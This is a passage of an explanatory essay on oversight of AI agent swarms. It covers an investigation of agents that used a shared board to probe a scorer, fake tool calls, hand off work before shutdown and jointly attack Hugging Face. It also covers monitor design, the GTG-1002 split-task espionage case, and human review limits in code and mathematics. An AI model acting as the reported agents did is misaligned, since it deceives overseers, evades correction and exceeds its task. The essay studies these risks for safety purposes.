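The analysts judged that about 60 agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version of the test did not do this.

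These numbers are less certain than the message tracing. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and the two leading motives were often hard to separate. An agent may also write down one reason and act partly for another.

### What the investigators could not establish

The agents' belief about the scorer gave them a reason to falsify their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain faked tool calls, in which the agent appeared to run one command but a different one ran. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They saw no sign of larger ones, but a successful large-scale forgery would be hard to detect.

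The agents also had trouble trusting each other's messages. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. But no outside registry confirmed who owned each key, and one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Signatures were still an improvement on names alone, though the investigators found that a name usually referred to the same agent throughout.

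The investigators relied on analyst agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol because reading everything themselves would have taken far too long. The analysts once overlooked a large amount of data and once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One analyst reported that an agent had given a malicious change a harmless-looking label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

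About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found no case of an analyst lying but can't rule it out. Anderson recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another family, since copies of a model may fail together. The same precaution would make sense for an investigation.

The other 95% or so ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI had locked away after the incident, so the investigators couldn't rerun these agents without the message board to see whether they would still have attacked Hugging Face. The investigators also don't know why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

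### Safe members and an unsafe group

The missing experiment matters because a group can behave worse than its members would alone. Anderson argues that individual agents' safety properties often don't carry over to the group. One example is *corrigibility*, the willingness to accept correction or be shut down. If every agent stops when a person tells it to, but first passes its unfinished work to another agent, the group is hard to stop even though each agent is easy to stop. Agents on the message board did something similar when they passed on their notes before their runs ended.

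A group may also have abilities that no member has. Some agents on the board risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. One method was to leave behind a script that would report on the scorer after the agent had submitted its answer and shut down. A lone agent would gain nothing from this, because it would no longer be running when the report arrived, but the board let later agents use what the script found.

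Checking each action separately can miss a harmful plan that is split among several agents. Anderson gives the example of GTG-1002, a hacking group that used Claude for an espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude divide the campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave these to separate sub-agents. The log of any one sub-agent might show nothing suspicious, so investigators would need a record that connects all the tasks to the request behind them.

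It is less clear how much the group changed the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined the attack, often while recognising that it was outside their task. This looks like strong social influence, but as Anderson notes, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those on it were probably more willing to misbehave than the rest. Running the same tasks with and without a shared board would separate the group's influence from the agents' existing willingness to misbehave.

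Identifying the agents that joined the attack also doesn't determine who should answer for it. People at OpenAI chose the test, set up the shared store and turned off safeguards that might have blocked many of the agents' actions. The store had already failed on 4 July because agents were using it so heavily. OpenAI investigated, replaced it and allowed testing to resume on 7 July, a day before the new message board appeared. Anyone investigating responsibility would have to find out what the company knew at that point.

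METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the broader inquiry METR wants, which would try to trace misbehaviour to the training runs that reinforced it and assess whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR expects this could take weeks or months.

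### Who discovered the enzyme system?

People can also disagree about who deserves credit for a swarm's success. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual biological system in bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents searched a huge database for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for one of them.

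Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their work, but they had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared key findings with it. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre's main concern is whether Anthropic used this information to train later models. Tristan Buckmaster had raised a similar question about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result.

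Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic accepts that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme and claims to have discovered only the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had also found the pattern, more than a year earlier. NDTV adds that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

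Dated drafts or laboratory records could settle the part of the dispute about who was first, but it is harder to establish whether Claude made the discovery independently. Complete logs would show every database and paper that the 950 agents opened during the 21 hours, and the exact prompts, which Anthropic has not described, would show how far its scientists directed the search. Neither would show what the model had learned in training, because a model doesn't record where its knowledge came from.

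An outside auditor could search Claude's training data for distinctive passages from Mestre's drafts and conversations. A match would seriously weaken Anthropic's claim of independence. The claim would gain support if the search found nothing, although a search for exact passages could miss a paraphrase. If the drafts are as old as Mestre says and the training data contain no trace of them, his group found the system first and Claude later found it independently.

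Neither outcome would show what the system does, which Anthropic's researchers have not yet worked out. Outside scientists quoted by Scripps News considered the finding interesting but preliminary.

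## How much of the output people can check

Outside scientists can examine a single enzyme system within days, but OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts. If a qualified mathematician needed 40 hours to check each one, checking them all would take 28,880 hours, or about 16 person-years at 1,800 working hours a year.

Forty hours is an assumption, and it is probably low for papers of more than 100 pages. Hales's referees could not fully certify the Kepler proof even after four years. Checking is also hard to share out, because an expert on prime numbers can't check a paper on graph colouring, and some questions have only a few specialists.

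Lean reduces the amount of checking people have to do but doesn't eliminate it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's collection had formal proofs for 300 of the 719 results left after the withdrawals. Even if people didn't have to check those 300, checking the other 419 would take more than nine person-years. Journal editors were already receiving more AI proofs than they could vet, according to Scientific American. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, objects that such a release leaves researchers with the unpaid work of checking texts that may not have been written for people to read.

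### What happened to review at one company

Software companies have run into the same limit. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of one company asked engineers to use AI tools to double their output within a year. He measured output in merged *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before they become part of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

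Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, the average number of pull requests per month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI tools don't explain all of the increase. When the researchers compared developers before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone, their main estimate was a factor of 1.46. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

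The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to check, and the typical change was longer.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

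Because the total tripled while human coverage fell, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed must have grown roughly ninefold. The number that received a written comment grew about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment, which roughly doubled for the median reviewer. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the steady rate of commenting suggests that each person's capacity for close review was fairly fixed.

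The company's usual signs of trouble barely changed. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than a new feature. He and his colleagues fairly read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show that quality held up.

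Developers revert a change only if someone notices a serious fault and traces it to that change. They won't revert an undiscovered security hole, or code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. Rapid growth in the number of changes also makes the share reverted look too low. If 100 changes made in January lead to two reverts in April, when developers make 200 changes, the reverts are only 1% of April's changes, even though 2% of January's were reverted. The AI label may also have gone mainly to safer changes. To find out whether quality had fallen, engineers would have to re-examine random samples of changes from before and after with equal care.

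These figures come from one company with generous AI budgets, so they may not apply to others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. In these projects, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and this rate stayed level. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. The group most like the operators of a swarm is "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. The review rate for their pull requests fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so part of the difference between them and other contributors comes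 from who they are.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) finds no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the problem of volume. Its interviews suggest that developers often turn to AI review because they already have too much to read. In the study, 89% of developers said they check whether the AI's comments are valid, which also takes time.

### Auditing by sample

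When people can't read all of the output, they can estimate how much of it is wrong by checking a random sample. If 4.9% of a large collection is wrong, a random sample of 60 items will contain no errors only 5% of the time. So if reviewers check 60 random items and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the collection is wrong.

| Items checked, all correct | Share that may still be wrong (95% confidence) | Review time at 40 hours each |
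|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 0.4 person-years |
| 60 | 5% | 1.3 person-years |
| 300 | 1% | 6.7 person-years |

Checking 60 papers from OpenAI's collection would have taken 1.3 person-years, instead of 16 for all 722. If those 60 had no errors, up to 5% of the other 662 papers, or 33, could still have been wrong. The sample size needed for this limit hardly depends on the size of the collection. Sixty error-free entries from the Virtual Biotech's 50,000 clinical trials would also give a 5% limit, but that would allow up to 2,500 wrong entries.

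The calculation applies only if the sample is chosen at random, not selected by the developer. It also assumes that reviewers recognise every error in the sample. If they miss half, the error rate could be nearly 10% even when they find no errors in a sample of 60. Agents tend to make the same mistakes, which makes those mistakes easier to find by sampling. If all the agents misread one column of data and this spoiled a fifth of the entries, a sample of 60 would almost certainly include some of the spoiled entries.

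Sampling works poorly when a single bad item can do great damage. If one change in 1,000 contains a dangerous security hole, a sample of 60 has only a 6% chance of including it. He and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review. Suppose a team has 100 hours to review 1,000 changes, at an hour each, and 50 of the changes affect payments or passwords, where a mistake would do the most harm. The team could read all 50 and use the remaining hours to read a random sample of 50 from the other 950. If that sample has no mistakes, at most about 6% of those 950 are wrong.

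A single error can do more damage when results depend on each other. Whereas a collection of separate gene reports is still 95% usable if 5% of them are wrong, one false step in a 1,000-step proof can leave the conclusion without support if each step relies on the one before. A reviewer who checks 60 steps at random has a 94% chance of missing the false one, and would need to check 950 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

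People could not have established the August proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by checking a sample of its theorems, because even a tiny error rate is too high, as with the 500 articles of the classification. If each of the proof's 29,511 theorems had one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all were right would be about 5%.

OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts were a short chain of this kind. According to The Indian Express, only one of the three contained the sign error, but the other two relied on a construction from it. thezvi adds in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three were among those without Lean proofs. A reviewer who checked only one of the two dependent papers could have accepted the borrowed construction and found nothing wrong. Reviewers should therefore start with the results that the most others depend on.

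### Working code and a poor argument

An audit also needs reviewers who can recognize errors, and in open-ended research that can take an expert on the exact question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the findings. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

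One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built to handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, could delegate to sub-agents, and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing power for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. The authors still scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and clearly rejected both.

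In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no useful signal of this kind existed. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this "a huge leap". The persona paper relied on a handful of character traits that looked hand-picked, and on a small set of training examples with little justification.

Rerunning the code would have confirmed the numbers in both papers without revealing these faults. A test suite can't detect that six failed attempts are too few to show that a seventh would fail, and nobody can formalize "this experiment was a fair test of the question" for Lean to check. The logs also showed that the persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, a warning sign that was missing from the finished papers.

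AI reviewers did better than the other automatic checks. They raised most of the faults the experts raised, including the hand-picked traits, and the agents' built-in reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. The experts mainly helped by judging which faults mattered most. It is unclear whether the stricter AI reviewers can recognise good research, because neither paper was good and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done as well.

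Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers, a small sample, because grading each one took experts days. The shortage of human reviewers therefore limited their experiment too. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, though developers have since released stronger models.

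### Wrong results and results nobody understands

Some of the sharpest objections to AI output come from mathematicians, even though they have a checker that covers every step. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published an open letter called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. A week later, more than 7,000 people had signed it, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

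In their letter, the medallists describe solving problems as a tool for reaching conceptual understanding and warn that producing true-or-false statements ever faster could work against that goal. Infobae's *Matemáticos destacados firman carta que acusa a las empresas de IA* (2026) summarises their reasoning. After someone solved a famous problem, mathematicians used to discuss and simplify the solution until students could learn it. Companies now announce solutions hurriedly, without isolating the new methods or citing earlier work properly. The medallists fear that if nobody takes the time to absorb these solutions, mathematicians could stop passing on ideas. They also accept that AI could improve and speed up the study of mathematics.

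Nearly all of this would still apply if every AI proof were correct. Better tools are reducing the separate worry that results are wrong. Hales's project took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines to formalize the Kepler proof, and he now considers automatic formalization a practical reality. But a proof can pass Lean's checks without anyone understanding it, and more such checks won't help people understand it.

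Both worries arise in a dispute about the Navier–Stokes result. According to a preprint described in The Indian Express, the Lean proof does not follow the argument in OpenAI's paper. If that is right, the theorem is still true as long as the formal statement matches the official problem, but a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why it is true would be studying an argument that Lean never checked.

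Terence Tao, one of the signatories, expanded on the medallists' point in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October. In his slides, *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), he argues that mathematics developed when proofs were scarce. Solving a hard problem usually took new insight, so counting solved problems was a reasonable way to measure progress. Now that AI can produce many proofs, the count can rise without anyone gaining insight, and Tao calls further "blind optimization" of problem-solving actively harmful. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a coast but are not the destination.

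People can learn from attempting a proof even when the attempt fails. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125), which are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next are 6 and 6. He noticed that doing this with *n*th powers always ends in a constant, *n*! (here 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This didn't prove the theorem, but he understood the subject much better when he met it again in class.

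In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) disagrees with the letter's ranking of goals. Mathematicians differ in whether they seek understanding in order to solve problems or solve problems in order to understand, and he doesn't want to call either temperament wrong. He still agrees that the field faces a crisis. David Bessis, a former research mathematician, leans further towards understanding. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls that one of his best theorems was easy to prove once he had the right definitions, but finding them was hard. Those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book by others. A count of proved theorems would have missed most of that contribution.

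Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, welcomed OpenAI's October results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) makes fun of the Association for Human Mathematics for complaining that mathematicians had not asked for the work. But he also wants to keep human understanding at the centre. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but expects uses to follow once people understand the ideas behind them. He mentions the alternative of letting AI models understand and apply the ideas as well.

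Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied to the medallists that the accepted forms of proof and understanding have changed before. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs, and the classification of finite simple groups is already too large for any one person to absorb. A whole community may have to interpret an AI proof together, and he sees nothing necessarily wrong with that. This is a good answer to anyone who insists that one person must grasp the entire proof, but it deals less well with the problem of pace, because hundreds more proofs may arrive before the community has interpreted the first. The classification is also an imperfect precedent, because each article in it had an author who understood it when it appeared.

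OpenAI said it drew on the advice and public recommendations of AGMAI, a group of mathematicians, in deciding how to release its results. Peter Woit, the critic of the Yang–Mills claim, points out in *Slopocalypse* that one of the group's leading recommendations was to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems. Its reply therefore covers how it publishes results but not how fast it produces them.

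Others expect mathematicians to adapt. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, finds the community's responses generally positive in tone, even though daily professional life is bound to change. Bumiller, in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*, reports that Tao and others want stronger oral defences in mathematical training. An examiner can question a student in person to find out whether the student understands a proof, no matter who or what wrote it.

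### Relying on work that nobody has read

People already depend on a lot of work they have never checked. Pilots trust altimeters without studying their design, patients take drugs without seeing the trial data, and mathematicians use the classification of finite simple groups without reading its 10,000-page proof.

People have different grounds for relying on an altimeter, a drug or a theorem. Technicians have compared the altimeter with known heights, so they know its likely error. A regulator has examined the drug, keeps records and can withdraw it, and the manufacturer has to answer for harm. The specialists behind the theorem have reputations to lose, and colleagues who trained elsewhere can give a second opinion.

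People can check Lean's results against those of independent kernels. They can't tell how reliable an AI reviewer is until someone measures its false-acceptance rate, and another copy of the same model is a poor second opinion.

People who favour relying on unread work can argue that human reading is not a very reliable check either. Kirgis and colleagues recall that NeurIPS twice gave the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A computer check was able to certify the Kepler proof after human referees could not. Requiring people to understand each result before anyone uses it would hold agents to a standard that human institutions don't meet, and would delay correct, useful results for years.

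One argument against relying on unread work is that people understand the altimeter, but perhaps nobody understands a design that a swarm produced and automatic checks approved. An altimeter calculates height from air pressure, so it gives a wrong reading when the weather changes, and pilots know to adjust it. Tao considers this lack of understanding less dangerous in pure mathematics than in power grids, air traffic control, drug development or chip design, according to ITHome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来*. In those fields, a solution can be right in the mathematical model and still not be what people wanted, for example because it exploits something the model leaves out. Relying on unread work may also leave fewer people able to check the growing output, because engineers who stop reading code and students who stop struggling with problems will probably become worse reviewers.

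The case against using output that people have not fully checked is stronger wherever a mistake could do harm before anyone notices it. A laboratory can follow up a lead from the brain study without retracing the agent's reasoning, because the experiment will test the lead and a failure would waste only time and money. Once Lean has checked a proof, a mathematician need only read the theorem's statement and definitions before using it. The operator of a power grid should not give a swarm's program control just because it passed its tests. Engineers who know the grid should first read the specification and every part of the code that can cut off power, audit a sample of the rest, and run the program beside the existing system without letting it control anything. If the operator has too few engineers to do this, it should not yet give the program control.
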